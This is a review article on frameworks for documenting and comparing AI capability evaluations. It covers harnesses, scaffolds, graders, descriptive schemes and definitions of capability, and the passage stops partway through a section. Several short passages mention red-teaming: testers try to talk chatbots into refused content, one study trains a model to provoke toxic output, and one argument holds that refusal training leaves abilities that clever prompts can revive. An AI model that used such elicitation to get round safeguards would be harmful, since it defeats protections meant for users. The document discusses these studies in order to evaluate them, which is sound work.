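# Frameworks for describing and comparing AI capability evaluations

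## What a capability evaluation is and why two scores may not be comparable

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as solve physics problems, repair a computer program or find a flaw in a network. Most are like exams, in which an evaluator (the person or organisation running the test) gives the system a set of questions or tasks, has the answers scored, and publishes the result as a percentage. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that regulators want these tests to show whether a system is safe to release, while companies want to know whether it can take over a particular task, and that both groups use the term "capability evaluations".

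The percentage depends on the system and on many decisions by the evaluator, but it does not show what those decisions were. One question from an invented test can illustrate most of them.

### From one question to a published percentage

Suppose some teachers write a science test of 100 multiple-choice questions. Question 41 asks how fast a block is moving at the bottom of a frictionless slope five metres high if it starts from rest at the top. The options are (A) 5, (B) 7, (C) 10 and (D) 14 metres per second. An annotator records C as the right answer before any system sees the question. A single question or task like this is called an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, released for others to use.

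The evaluator usually puts the item in a template that adds instructions, such as to reason step by step and finish with a line reading "Answer:" and a letter. The template may also include a few solved examples. The full text sent to the system is called the prompt.

The evaluator sends the prompt to the model, the trained network that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens. The evaluator can set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. On many recent models the evaluator can also set the reasoning effort, which is roughly the amount of working the model produces before it answers. Question 41 needs nothing else, but a task that involved running code or searching the web would also need a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent.

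Another piece of software, the harness, feeds all 100 items to the model and scores the replies. A well-known one is the Language Model Evaluation Harness of 2021. Its developers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) that they built it because they had often struggled to reproduce the results in published papers. (Many recent papers on agents use "harness" for the scaffold, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

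Now suppose the model replies: "The speed is about 9.9 m/s, so C." A simple grading program that searches for "Answer:" and a letter would find no match and mark this correct reply wrong. A human grader would accept it. A second language model acting as grader probably would too, though it would make other mistakes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels items beforehand, from whoever judges the outputs, and notes that the literature often uses "annotator" for both.

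The last component is the metric, the rule that turns judgements into a number. With accuracy as the metric, each item scores 1 or 0 and the aggregate score is the mean, so 73 correct items out of 100 give 73%. If the model tries each item several times, the evaluator must also decide how to combine the tries, and this choice can change the score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt. Averaging over four attempts gives the item an expected score of 0.5. Counting the item as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds gives it an expected score of 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 0.94.

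### Tests of other things

Several other kinds of test look much like a capability evaluation, and people sometimes report them under the same name.

- A propensity test measures what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, a distinction that *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts in nearly those words. The tests in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) cover risk aversion, among other tendencies.
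- A safeguard test measures how well a developer's protections hold up under attack, for example when testers try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions that it should refuse to give.
- A human uplift study measures how much better people perform with the system than with ordinary tools such as internet search. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with access to leading language models as well, and had them attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks.
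- A study of real-world effects looks at what happens once people use the system, for example whether employees who have a language model get more work done. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for assessments of this kind, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

In practice, a capability score can also reflect a model's safeguards, elicitation and propensities. If safeguards are switched on during a chemistry test, the model may refuse an item that it could have answered, and the harness records a failure. Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out the performance that the evaluator wants to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that readers often cannot tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits or from weak elicitation.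 In the experiments of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

Evaluators also deliberately combine different kinds of evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using human studies to learn what level of capability would be worrying, then tracking that level with automated tests, which cost far less.

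### Where two runs of the same test diverge

Suppose evaluators A and B both run the invented science test on the same model. Each makes a defensible choice wherever the instructions don't specify what to do.

| Point of choice | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | All 100 | 96, after four fail to load |
| Response format | Four options | No options, free answer |
| Prompt | Question alone | Five solved examples first |
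| Model settings | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
| Access to the model | The developer's own service | Another company's servers |
| Scaffold | None | Calculator and web search |
| Limits | 2,000 tokens per reply | 32,000 tokens per reply |
| Grader | Program that looks for a letter | Second language model |
| Attempts | One per item | Four, any success counts |

Two evaluators can make different choices about how to run a test and then both publish a percentage under the same test name. The effect of such choices on the score ranges from undetectable to a difference spanning most of the scale, and no single correction factor fits the published experiments.

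Prompt wording seems to matter fairly little for recent reasoning models on simple multiple-choice tests. The research organisation Epoch AI looked at four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each package used a different prompt template, and there were three different default temperatures among them. *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and these differences were not statistically significant. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that developers' own GPQA scores for a selection of top models did not differ significantly from its independent runs. With only 198 questions, however, a real gap of a few points could easily go undetected.

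A mismatch between the prompt and the scoring method can greatly distort scores. Software can score a multiple-choice item by letting the model write its answer or by reading the probability the model assigns to each option letter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a spread of 56.10 percentage points across configurations of the same test when one configuration paired a template with an incompatible scoring position. The three compatible configurations still differed by 2.00 points, enough to reorder models that are one or two points apart. The gap between the two scoring methods was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so an evaluator who checks a method on one model family learns rather little about how it will behave on another.

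The scaffold is usually the first thing to ask about when comparing agents' scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, tested each of ten models with five scaffolds and two sets of tools. For a given model and toolset, the median gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4.

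Scaffolds made little difference on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), however, which tests whether agents can organise scattered information. The average effect of each scaffold was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Most scaffold effects were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, models and scaffolds, so the results do not conflict, but the size of the effect on a third benchmark cannot be assumed without measuring it.

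Scores can also differ because of details that few readers would check. A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found one host where the requested reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. The memory available to the test machine also matters. When Anthropic ran the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations, with the same model, scaffold and tasks, success rates rose as the limits loosened.

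The test items may also differ. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. It also turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology benchmark, into an open-ended test for its o3 model to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can take them into account only if they know about them.

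A benchmark may have no exact original procedure for an evaluator to follow. The audit in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) separates what a benchmark's documentation describes from what its released code does. Where the two were incomplete or disagreed, the auditors had to choose a setting and record the choice.

Sometimes the name of the test is ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, to its accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500, in one collection of results. Another score "on MATH" could come from different problems and a different scoring rule.

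### Interpreting, repeating and comparing

People who want evaluations described in a common way want readers to be able to interpret results correctly, compare them meaningfully, and reproduce them. These three aims call for different information. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures in all three to poor documentation.

To interpret the 73%, a reader needs to know what the teachers were trying to measure (the construct), what sort of questions they wrote, and perhaps how well students do on them. The exact temperature matters much less. To repeat the result, another evaluator needs the temperature, the full prompt, the model version, the code and many other details, but doesn't need to know what the test is for. A result can therefore be repeatable but hard to interpret. The reverse can also happen. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed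 report may not let others repeat the result when the evaluator used a private test or an unreleased version of a model.

Comparing two scores requires information about both runs, but full documentation may show that they are not comparable. What has to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, gives the clearest rule: scoring criteria and graders should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ between models if the evaluator wants to see the best that each can do. A prompt that suits one model but confuses another is a poor test of the second model's ability. However, when prompts and settings differ, the evaluator may work harder on one model than on the other, and some of the difference in scores then reflects that work. Epoch AI describes the same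 trade-off for agents and recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out what the best systems can do.

### From datasheets to documented evaluations

Researchers began by documenting the things around an evaluation, such as its datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that each dataset come with answers to questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and how others should use it. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They did not intend a datasheet to demonstrate that a test built on the data measures what it claims to measure (construct validity).

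Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed something similar for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card would be a one- to two-page document with nine sections. Three directly concerned testing: the metrics, the evaluation data, and the results broken down by group, for example by age and skin type together. The two sample cards described systems with one narrow job each, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

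The evaluation was thus only one part of a document about the model. Bordes and colleagues object that a model card includes performance figures but offers no structured way to record how they were obtained. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues add in *EvalCards* (2025) that the original template does not require a developer to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. This omission was minor for a smile detector but became serious when a single general-purpose model could face hundreds of tests, each with its own prompt template and scaffold. Several frameworks devoted to the evaluation itself appeared in 2025, but in January 2026 NIST still wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

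Authors most often cite medicine as the precedent. Mitchell and colleagues compared model cards to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, and McCaslin and colleagues point to CONSORT, a widely adopted checklist for reporting randomised trials. Medical researchers have since extended both to AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, covering details such as which version of an algorithm a trial used (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026), and TRIPOD-LLM is a 19-item guideline that covers language models (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). McCaslin and colleagues warn that not every lesson from medicine will apply to AI. One difference is that a medical journal can send a trial report back to its authors for missing details, whereas an AI developer publishes its own model report, often under commercial time pressure.

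## The main descriptive frameworks and the words they use

Evaluators need shared names for their design choices before they can compare them. A descriptive framework provides named dimensions for recording how someone designed an evaluation, without prescribing how they should have designed it. One of the better-known frameworks has seven dimensions and fits in a small table, and another is a questionnaire with 27 questions.

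### Seven dimensions and three biological-threat tests

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a short framework of seven dimensions for evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The framework assumes that the designer has already decided what to measure, such as reasoning ability, and what to test, such as a model or a whole product. The dimensions describe the remaining choices of method. The researchers identified them by examining numerous evaluations and accept that the list is not exhaustive.

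They tried it on three evaluations of whether AI could help someone mount a biological attack. The evaluations came from RAND (a US research organisation), OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Dimension | What it records | RAND | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Where the test takes place | Computer lab | Computer lab | Computer lab |
| Task type | What kind of task it is | Open-ended, subjective | Open-ended, objective | Open-ended, subjective |
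| Input source | Who or what supplies the inputs | Human subjects | Human subjects | Human evaluators |
| Interaction style | One exchange or several | Iterative | Iterative | Single turn |
| Duration | How long the test lasts | More than one session | Single sitting | Single sitting |
| Metric type | What kind of number comes out | Relative feasibility | Relative performance | Incidence |
| Scoring method | Who or what does the scoring | Human experts | Human experts | Human experts |

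The rows on input source and metric type matter most here. RAND and OpenAI ran human uplift studies, in which they recruited people, gave some only the internet and others a model as well, and compared what the groups produced. Google DeepMind worked with experts to write adversarial prompts, sent them to the model and counted the problematic replies. All three organisations could summarise their findings as "the model's biological risk", although RAND and OpenAI tested people using a model and Google DeepMind tested the model alone. Dow and colleagues think uplift studies fit the worry that AI lowers the barrier for human attackers, while testing the model alone avoids the noise from differences between people.

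The last row is harder to interpret. All three organisations relied on human experts for scoring, which might mean that expert judgement is essential for this subject, or that evaluators should look for alternatives. Dow and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the coding doesn't show which is right.

The scheme can also help people design evaluations. One lab session could probably show whether a system produces stereotypes. The setting and duration dimensions suggest using long-term field tests to find out whether the system reinforces unjust social hierarchies.

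The seven entries leave out much, including the number of participants, the model version and the task wording. Dow and colleagues warn that such a short list could give an illusion of simplicity, and that designers who rely on it might overlook any choice not listed.

### An evaluation taken apart

Carro and colleagues' framework is much more detailed. It has seven elements, most with two or more parts, and the invented science test with the sliding block can illustrate all seven.

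The evaluation target consists of the capability and the objective. For the science test, the capability might be solving school physics problems, and the objective might be to compare several models. Another evaluator could use the same 100 items for a different objective, such as checking whether one model is good enough for a tutoring product.

The task element covers the form of the answer, the number of steps and the number of turns. Question 41 is closed-ended because the model chooses from four options, and it takes a single step and a single turn. An agent asked to plan an analysis, write code and draw a chart would have an open-ended, multi-step task.

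The evaluated subject is whatever the capability claim is about. Usually this is an AI system, but it can be an evaluation method if the researchers are testing the method. Carro and colleagues separate the subject's identity conditions from its operational context. Identity conditions are the fixed facts that distinguish the system from others, such as its name, version, architecture and any fine-tuning. The operational context is everything that could change between two runs of the same system: the means of access, the temperature, the tools, the limit on tokens or queries, and the hardware.

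The system inputs category includes where the inputs came from, how the researchers built the dataset, how large it is, and which prompting techniques they used to turn each item into the text the model received.

The fifth element, unhelpfully named "evaluation instance", is how outputs are judged. It covers the criteria for a good answer, the human or model that applies them, and the instructions given to that judge, such as to mark an answer right or wrong, rate it from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. The science test needs no judge because an annotator had already recorded C as the answer to question 41.

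Measurement covers the metric and any baselines. Carro and colleagues insist on separating the criterion from the metric, because an evaluator who confuses them can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one. For example, the correct reply that the grading program marked wrong met the criterion, correctness, but still scored 0.

The last element is result analysis, which includes looking at where and why a system fails, testing whether differences are larger than chance would produce, and suggesting future work.

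Four further items apply to all seven elements: the people who design and run the evaluation, ethical considerations, pilot tests, and ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component to see what changes. It helps to know whether the same person designed the evaluation and graded the outputs, because a designer who also grades may see what they expected to see.

### Why describe and not prescribe

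Carro and colleagues had several reasons not to tell evaluators what to do. They wanted a scheme that regulators, companies and newcomers could all use, so they adopted existing terms instead of creating a new taxonomy. Other guides divide an evaluation into stages in a fixed order, but Carro and colleagues wanted their scheme to fit evaluations however people had carried them out.

The best reason, in my view of the matter a decisive one for artificial tasks, is that good practice depends on the purpose.

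A researcher who borrows a task from cognitive science may deliberately make it artificial to rule out other explanations for a result. That design would fail a requirement that test items resemble real work, although the requirement would be sensible for someone deciding whether to replace a lawyer's research assistant.

The framework is less neutral than Carro and colleagues suggest, though. The longer version in their appendix contains plenty of advice, for instance that evaluators should publish full prompts and that a grading model should not come from the same family as the model it grades. Carro and colleagues credit this advice to the existing literature, but they still chose which advice to repeat and judged which choices deserve a field in the framework.

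They also wrongly describe their closest predecessor, the scheme of Dow and colleagues, as limited to safety evaluations. That scheme is limited to generative AI, as they say, but Dow and colleagues offer its dimensions for any concept related to a system's capabilities or risks. The two schemes differ mainly in how much detail they require.

### One evaluation under two schemes

A small study of code generation shows the difference. In 2024, Rasheed and colleagues tested seven language models on programming tasks. Seven software agents each collected code from one model, and another agent checked it. Carro and colleagues classified this study themselves. Dow and colleagues did not, so the middle column applies their definitions to the details Carro and colleagues give.

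| | Dow and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Settled beforehand, no field | Code generation |
| Systems tested | Settled beforehand, no field | Seven models, with parameter counts |
| Setting | Computer lab | No field |
| Task | Open-ended, objective | Open-ended, multi-step |
| Inputs | Human evaluators | Ten text prompts, new for this study |
| Prompting | No field | Instructions without examples |
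| Interaction | Single turn | Single turn, but several rounds for OpenAI's models |
| Duration | Unclear | No field |
| Scoring | Automated | Checking agent, plus star ratings for quality |
| Metric | Performance | Share of tasks solved at the first attempt |
| Baseline | No field | Not used |
| Statistics | No field | None mentioned |

The middle column would be the same for a careful study with 5,000 prompts, but the right-hand column shows that this one used ten, which affects how much we can conclude from the results. Each prompt is worth ten percentage points. A model with an even chance of solving each task independently would get three to seven right about 89% of the time, so two equally good models could finish 40 points apart. The entry on interaction is also useful because extra rounds for OpenAI's models might have given them an advantage.

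Carro and colleagues include no field for setting or duration. The omission matters little for ten programming prompts, but it would matter for the biological-threat studies, because RAND's participants worked for longer than OpenAI's. Neither column shows who awarded the stars.

### Empty cells and copied claims

The programming study is one of three papers that Carro and colleagues coded to demonstrate their framework. In another, Lee and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts that would make other models produce toxic text. The entry for the number of inputs in that study is "Not reported". An entry like this makes a gap hard to overlook, while someone reading a paper may not notice that a number is missing. The entry doesn't show whether Lee and colleagues left the number out or the coders failed to find it.

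The filled cells can also show why two results may not be comparable. Lee and colleagues attacked five models, using one toxicity classifier for two of them and a different one for the other three. If a model in the first group had a higher toxicity rate than one in the second, the difference in classifiers could be the reason.

However, a broad field can hide an omission, because a partly filled cell looks complete. "Operational context" is supposed to cover temperature, tools, token limits and hardware. The entry for the programming study lists direct access through the developers' APIs and the seven agents, but no temperature or token limit.

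The cell for identity conditions has a more serious problem. It lists GPT-4 with 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4 Turbo with 1.96 trillion, GPT-3.5 Turbo with 154 billion and Google Bard with 1.56 trillion, although these were closed models whose developers had not published the figures. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) The cell also gives CodeBERT, an open model, 355 million parameters, but the paper that introduced it gives about 125 million. Carro and colleagues copied all these figures from the study in the same format. They remark elsewhere that such details are not always available, but their table has no way to mark a figure as official, estimated or unsupported.

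Under qualitative analysis, the table records that performance does not strictly follow size, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more correct code than models with far more parameters. That finding depends on the unpublished counts and on ten prompts.

According to the same column, the inputs were ten task descriptions written for the study, but the scoring relied on HumanEval, a public benchmark with its own problems and tests for each. Nobody explains how tests for one set of problems could score answers to another. In the third use case, a study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 graded the answers of several models including ChatGPT, which comes from the same family. Carro and colleagues advise against grading within a model family in their text, but they do not flag the problem in their table.

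A descriptive scheme therefore records the claims in a paper without checking them. An extra column for the source of each entry would help readers tell which entries came from a developer and which were a third party's guess.

### A questionnaire for benchmarks

Eval Factsheets, the questionnaire by Bordes and colleagues, describes the test and leaves out any particular run of it. One completed sheet can therefore serve every model report that uses the benchmark. Its 27 questions fall into five groups:

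- Context asks who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose.
- Scope asks which capabilities and other properties it covers, and what kinds of input and output it uses.
- Structure asks where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it stays fixed or changes.
- Method asks who or what judges the outputs, by what procedure, and how much access to the model the test requires.
- Alignment asks about validity, baselines, robustness and known limitations.

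Some questions are mandatory and others optional. Bordes and colleagues wanted complete records but also wanted people to fill in the form, so they prioritized what another evaluator would need to repeat the test. The question about purpose is also useful in practice, because a benchmark built to help developers improve a model may be poor for deciding whether to release it. Developers improving a model want fast tests with detailed error reports, whereas someone deciding whether to release it needs good coverage of rare but serious failures.

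Three sample sheets accompany the proposal, and two contain contradictions. The sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates. The sheet for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, gives a total of 14 million images, but the development, validation and test sets it lists add up to only 1.35 million. Both sheets probably confuse the benchmark with a related one. Chatbot Arena is the continuous one, and the smaller image counts belong to a competition that used part of ImageNet. Both related benchmarks appear on the sheets under "similar benchmarks". Other people will make these mistakes too, since the form's own designers made them on famous benchmarks, and the fixed fields make the errors look rather authoritative.

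### Six schools of evaluation

Burden and colleagues used description for another purpose, which was to find out which design choices tend to occur together. They labelled more than 125 papers on eleven dimensions covering goals, methods and research culture. They then calculated how far each pair of papers differed, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of labels two papers share divided by the number of different labels they have between them. Two papers that share eight labels out of twelve are thus 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33, apart. When the researchers plotted the distances, the papers formed clusters that corresponded to six "paradigms":

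- Benchmarking (57% of the papers) gives every system the same tasks and usually averages the scores, mainly to compare systems.
- Evals (10%) looks for unsafe behaviour, often by attacking the system, and pays particular attention to the worst cases.
- Construct-oriented work (12%) uses answers to estimate underlying abilities, often with methods from psychology.
- Exploratory work (14%) starts with a hypothesis about how a system behaves and designs tasks to test it.
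- Real-world impact (3%) measures what changes when people use a system.
- TEVV (8%), short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, seeks guarantees or limits on how a system will behave, for example in a self-driving car.

Burden and colleagues deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, so the percentages do not show how common each paradigm is across the field. A few papers count towards two paradigms.

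One of their dimensions, "distribution summarisation", records whether a result is an average, an extreme, a function of something such as difficulty, or a description based on reading the outputs. Neither Dow and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues have a separate field for this. Suppose one team reports that a model answers safely 99% of the time, and another reports getting instructions for a weapon from the same model. The two findings are compatible, because the first is an average and the second is a worst case.

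Some dimensions were less useful. Whether a task asks the system to choose an answer or produce one did not help distinguish the paradigms. Averages and functions were sometimes hard to tell apart, since an average for each category of task is already a crude function. Burden and colleagues concede that such ambiguities could lead raters to classify the same paper differently.

### Whether two coders agree

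That concession is a problem for all four schemes, because if two careful people would fill in a table differently, a difference between two rows may come from the coders rather than the evaluations. None of the four papers reports a figure for agreement between coders.

The closest evidence comes from an older scheme in *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022), which defined 18 "facets" and applied them to 23 benchmarks, competitions and other tests. Four students working in AI did the rating, after practising on two tests and receiving feedback. They agreed consistently on seven facets, including whether scoring is automatic and what the test is for. They agreed moderately on five and often diverged on six, including "Capability", which covers whether a test measures only performance on a task or also an ability behind it.

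Cohn and Hernández-Orallo later extended the exercise to 36 tests in a chapter for the OECD. On the five facets with the least agreement, again including Capability, raters disagreed on a third to a half of the tests. Four raters covered 13 of the tests and two covered the other 23, and only unanimity counted as agreement. Raters tossing a coin on a two-option facet would have disagreed on 7/8 of the first group and 1/2 of the second, or about 64% overall. The real raters disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin.

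The chapter gives two explanations. Sometimes the documentation did not settle the question, so raters looked elsewhere and found different information. In other cases the facet was open to interpretation. For example, recognising objects could count as a visual capability or as a specific task. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that people can code the facets relatively reliably. This seems fair for the factual facets but harder to accept for Capability, which matters most for describing a capability evaluation.

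Narrower schemes have done better. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two raters coded 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions and agreed on 81 of 88 codes, for a kappa of about 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was lowest, at 0.58, on the dimension where they had to decide whether a benchmark deliberately measured a system's requests for clarification or merely happened to involve some refinement of the task. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers coded reports on a graded scale. Pairs of volunteers gave the same code in 333 of 390 double-checked cases and differed by more than one point in only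 15.

Reuel and colleagues report high agreement between reviewers (kappas of 0.865 to 0.895), but the reviewers were classifying 730 recommendations from papers about evaluation practice. These figures are little evidence of whether two people would describe the same evaluation in the same way.

I expect the frameworks of Dow and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues to show the same pattern as the older scheme, with good agreement on the number of prompts and much less on whether a task is "subjective" or what an evaluation's objective was.

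 Two people coding the same 20 papers independently would be enough for a first check.

### One word, several meanings

Some disagreements arise simply because the frameworks use the same words for different things. "Evaluator" is the worst case. Carro and colleagues use it for the human or model that judges a system's outputs, and call the people who design and run the test "evaluation practitioners". Burden and colleagues and NAAIMES (2026) use "evaluators" for the people who create and conduct the test. In Dow and colleagues' biological-threat table, the "human evaluator" supplies the inputs. Dhar and colleagues' template has an "Evaluator Identity" field for the outside party that assessed a model's risks.

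The word "evaluator" can mislead people about how independent a test was. "We used independent evaluators" might mean that another organisation ran the whole test, which is a much stronger assurance, or that the developer ran it and hired outsiders to mark the answers. Calling whoever judges the outputs a "grader" avoids the confusion, as does "judge", the term Bordes and colleagues use.

"Elicitation" similarly has two meanings. Carro and colleagues use it in the usual sense when they ask evaluators to report any techniques for revealing hidden capabilities. But their entry for the toxic-prompt study describes the capability under test as the capacity to "elicit undesirable responses", which means provoking a model into misbehaving. A report of "strong elicitation" could therefore mean that evaluators gave a model a lot of help to show what it can do, or that they tried hard to make it misbehave.

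Other words cause milder confusion. The "subject" is a human participant in Dow and colleagues' table but an AI system in Carro's and Burden's schemes. In Burden and colleagues' scheme, "protocol" records whether the tasks are fixed, generated, adapted to earlier answers or guided by a human. Bordes and colleagues use the word for the whole procedure, from choosing inputs to analysing results. Bordes and colleagues' "Alignment" section is about whether a test measures what it should, although in AI the word more often refers to whether a system's behaviour matches what people want.

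Three proposals use "evaluation card" or a similar name for different things, so a request for one should probably name the proposal. In November 2025 Dhar and colleagues introduced EvalCards, which summarise one model's results across many benchmarks. In December Bordes and colleagues published Eval Factsheets, whose sample sheets are headed "Evaluation Card" and describe one benchmark each. In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues released Evaluation Cards, a system that combines information on benchmarks, models and individual runs. Their comparison of related work includes both earlier proposals.

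## What a score is taken to say about a capability

The descriptive frameworks have a field for the capability under test, but an evaluator can enter "solving school physics problems" there without deciding what it would mean for a model to have that capability. If a model gets 73 of 100 items right, any broader claim about its abilities is an inference, and researchers disagree about what would justify it.

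### Succeeding when it tries

The most careful definition comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with the view that they think most machine learning researchers hold without spelling it out: a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it does X reliably. Background conditions include the prompt, the temperature and most of the other software around the model. (Carro and colleagues cite this paper for their own split between identity conditions and operational context.)

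On this view, a single lucky answer doesn't establish an ability, because success has to be reliable. A failure with one prompt doesn't rule the ability out either, because another prompt may work. This second point depends on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that competence in a badly lit room, even if they perform poorly there.

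A model can do badly on a test even if it has the capability being tested. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) mentions task demands unrelated to that capability, limits on computation, and interference from other mechanisms inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but still assigns a higher probability to the right completion. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, since human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

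A model can also perform well without the underlying competence. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that it relied largely on rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the second sentence reused words from the first. It did worse on items where those rules gave the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin discuss this case, as does *Representation in large language models* (2025). On the simple view, BERT had the ability because it succeeded reliably on the benchmark.

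Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to.

### What trying means for a model

The main difficulty is the word "tries", since a language model may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin use "tries to do X" as shorthand for cases where the best explanation of a model's output is that the output is directed at X. They propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to X, but not when the evaluator alters something that doesn't.

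In question 41 of the invented science test, for example, a block on a slope five metres high reaches about 10 metres per second, which is option C. If the evaluator raises the slope to ten metres, the answer changes to about 14 metres per second, option D, but if the evaluator only replaces the block with a crate, the answer is still C. A model that is solving the problem should answer D to the first variant and C to the second, whereas a model that has memorised "question 41, C" will probably answer C to both.

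In the full procedure, the evaluator runs many items under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how reliably the model succeeds on the rest. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish the ability. A negative result is always weaker evidence than a positive one, because the evaluator may not have found the right conditions.

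Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in every situation. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has no irrelevant change to try. And behaviour alone may not show which explanation of an output is best, so researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

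The test also seems too lenient on weak models. Suppose a model answers 60 items correctly and consistently, but on the other 40 it gives a different wrong answer each time the wording changes. Those 40 outputs fail the test because they aren't stable, so the evaluator discards them and scores the model as succeeding on 60 out of 60 attempts. Harding and Sharadin do warn that results are less trustworthy when the evaluator rejects many outputs. An evaluator who uses this procedure should at least publish the number rejected.

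The definition is more useful for thinking about refusals. Developers train models on human preferences so that they will decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model try less often, leaving the ability in place. A clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. The definition is harder to apply if training works so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. The model might still count as able, since it would succeed if it tried. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success.

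Other researchers define capability differently, and the definition can determine whether a model counts as having an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) credits a model with a capability only if its average score over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. Suppose a model scores 95% on a four-option test with one prompt but 25%, the chance rate, with nine slightly different ones. Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the ability, provided it was trying. Its average over the ten prompts is 32%, and it fails the wording requirement of *The Master Key Hypothesis*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead defines a model as able to solve a particular task if its probability of success within a fixed computing budget exceeds a chosen threshold.

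A safety team asking whether anyone could get dangerous help from a model should probably prefer the first definition, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A company buying a model for ordinary staff would find the average more useful.

### From a broad concept to a number

Even when evaluators agree on what it means to have a capability, they must still say which capability a test measures. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this. The method is adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, whose field has long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. It has four levels, which can be illustrated with mathematical reasoning.

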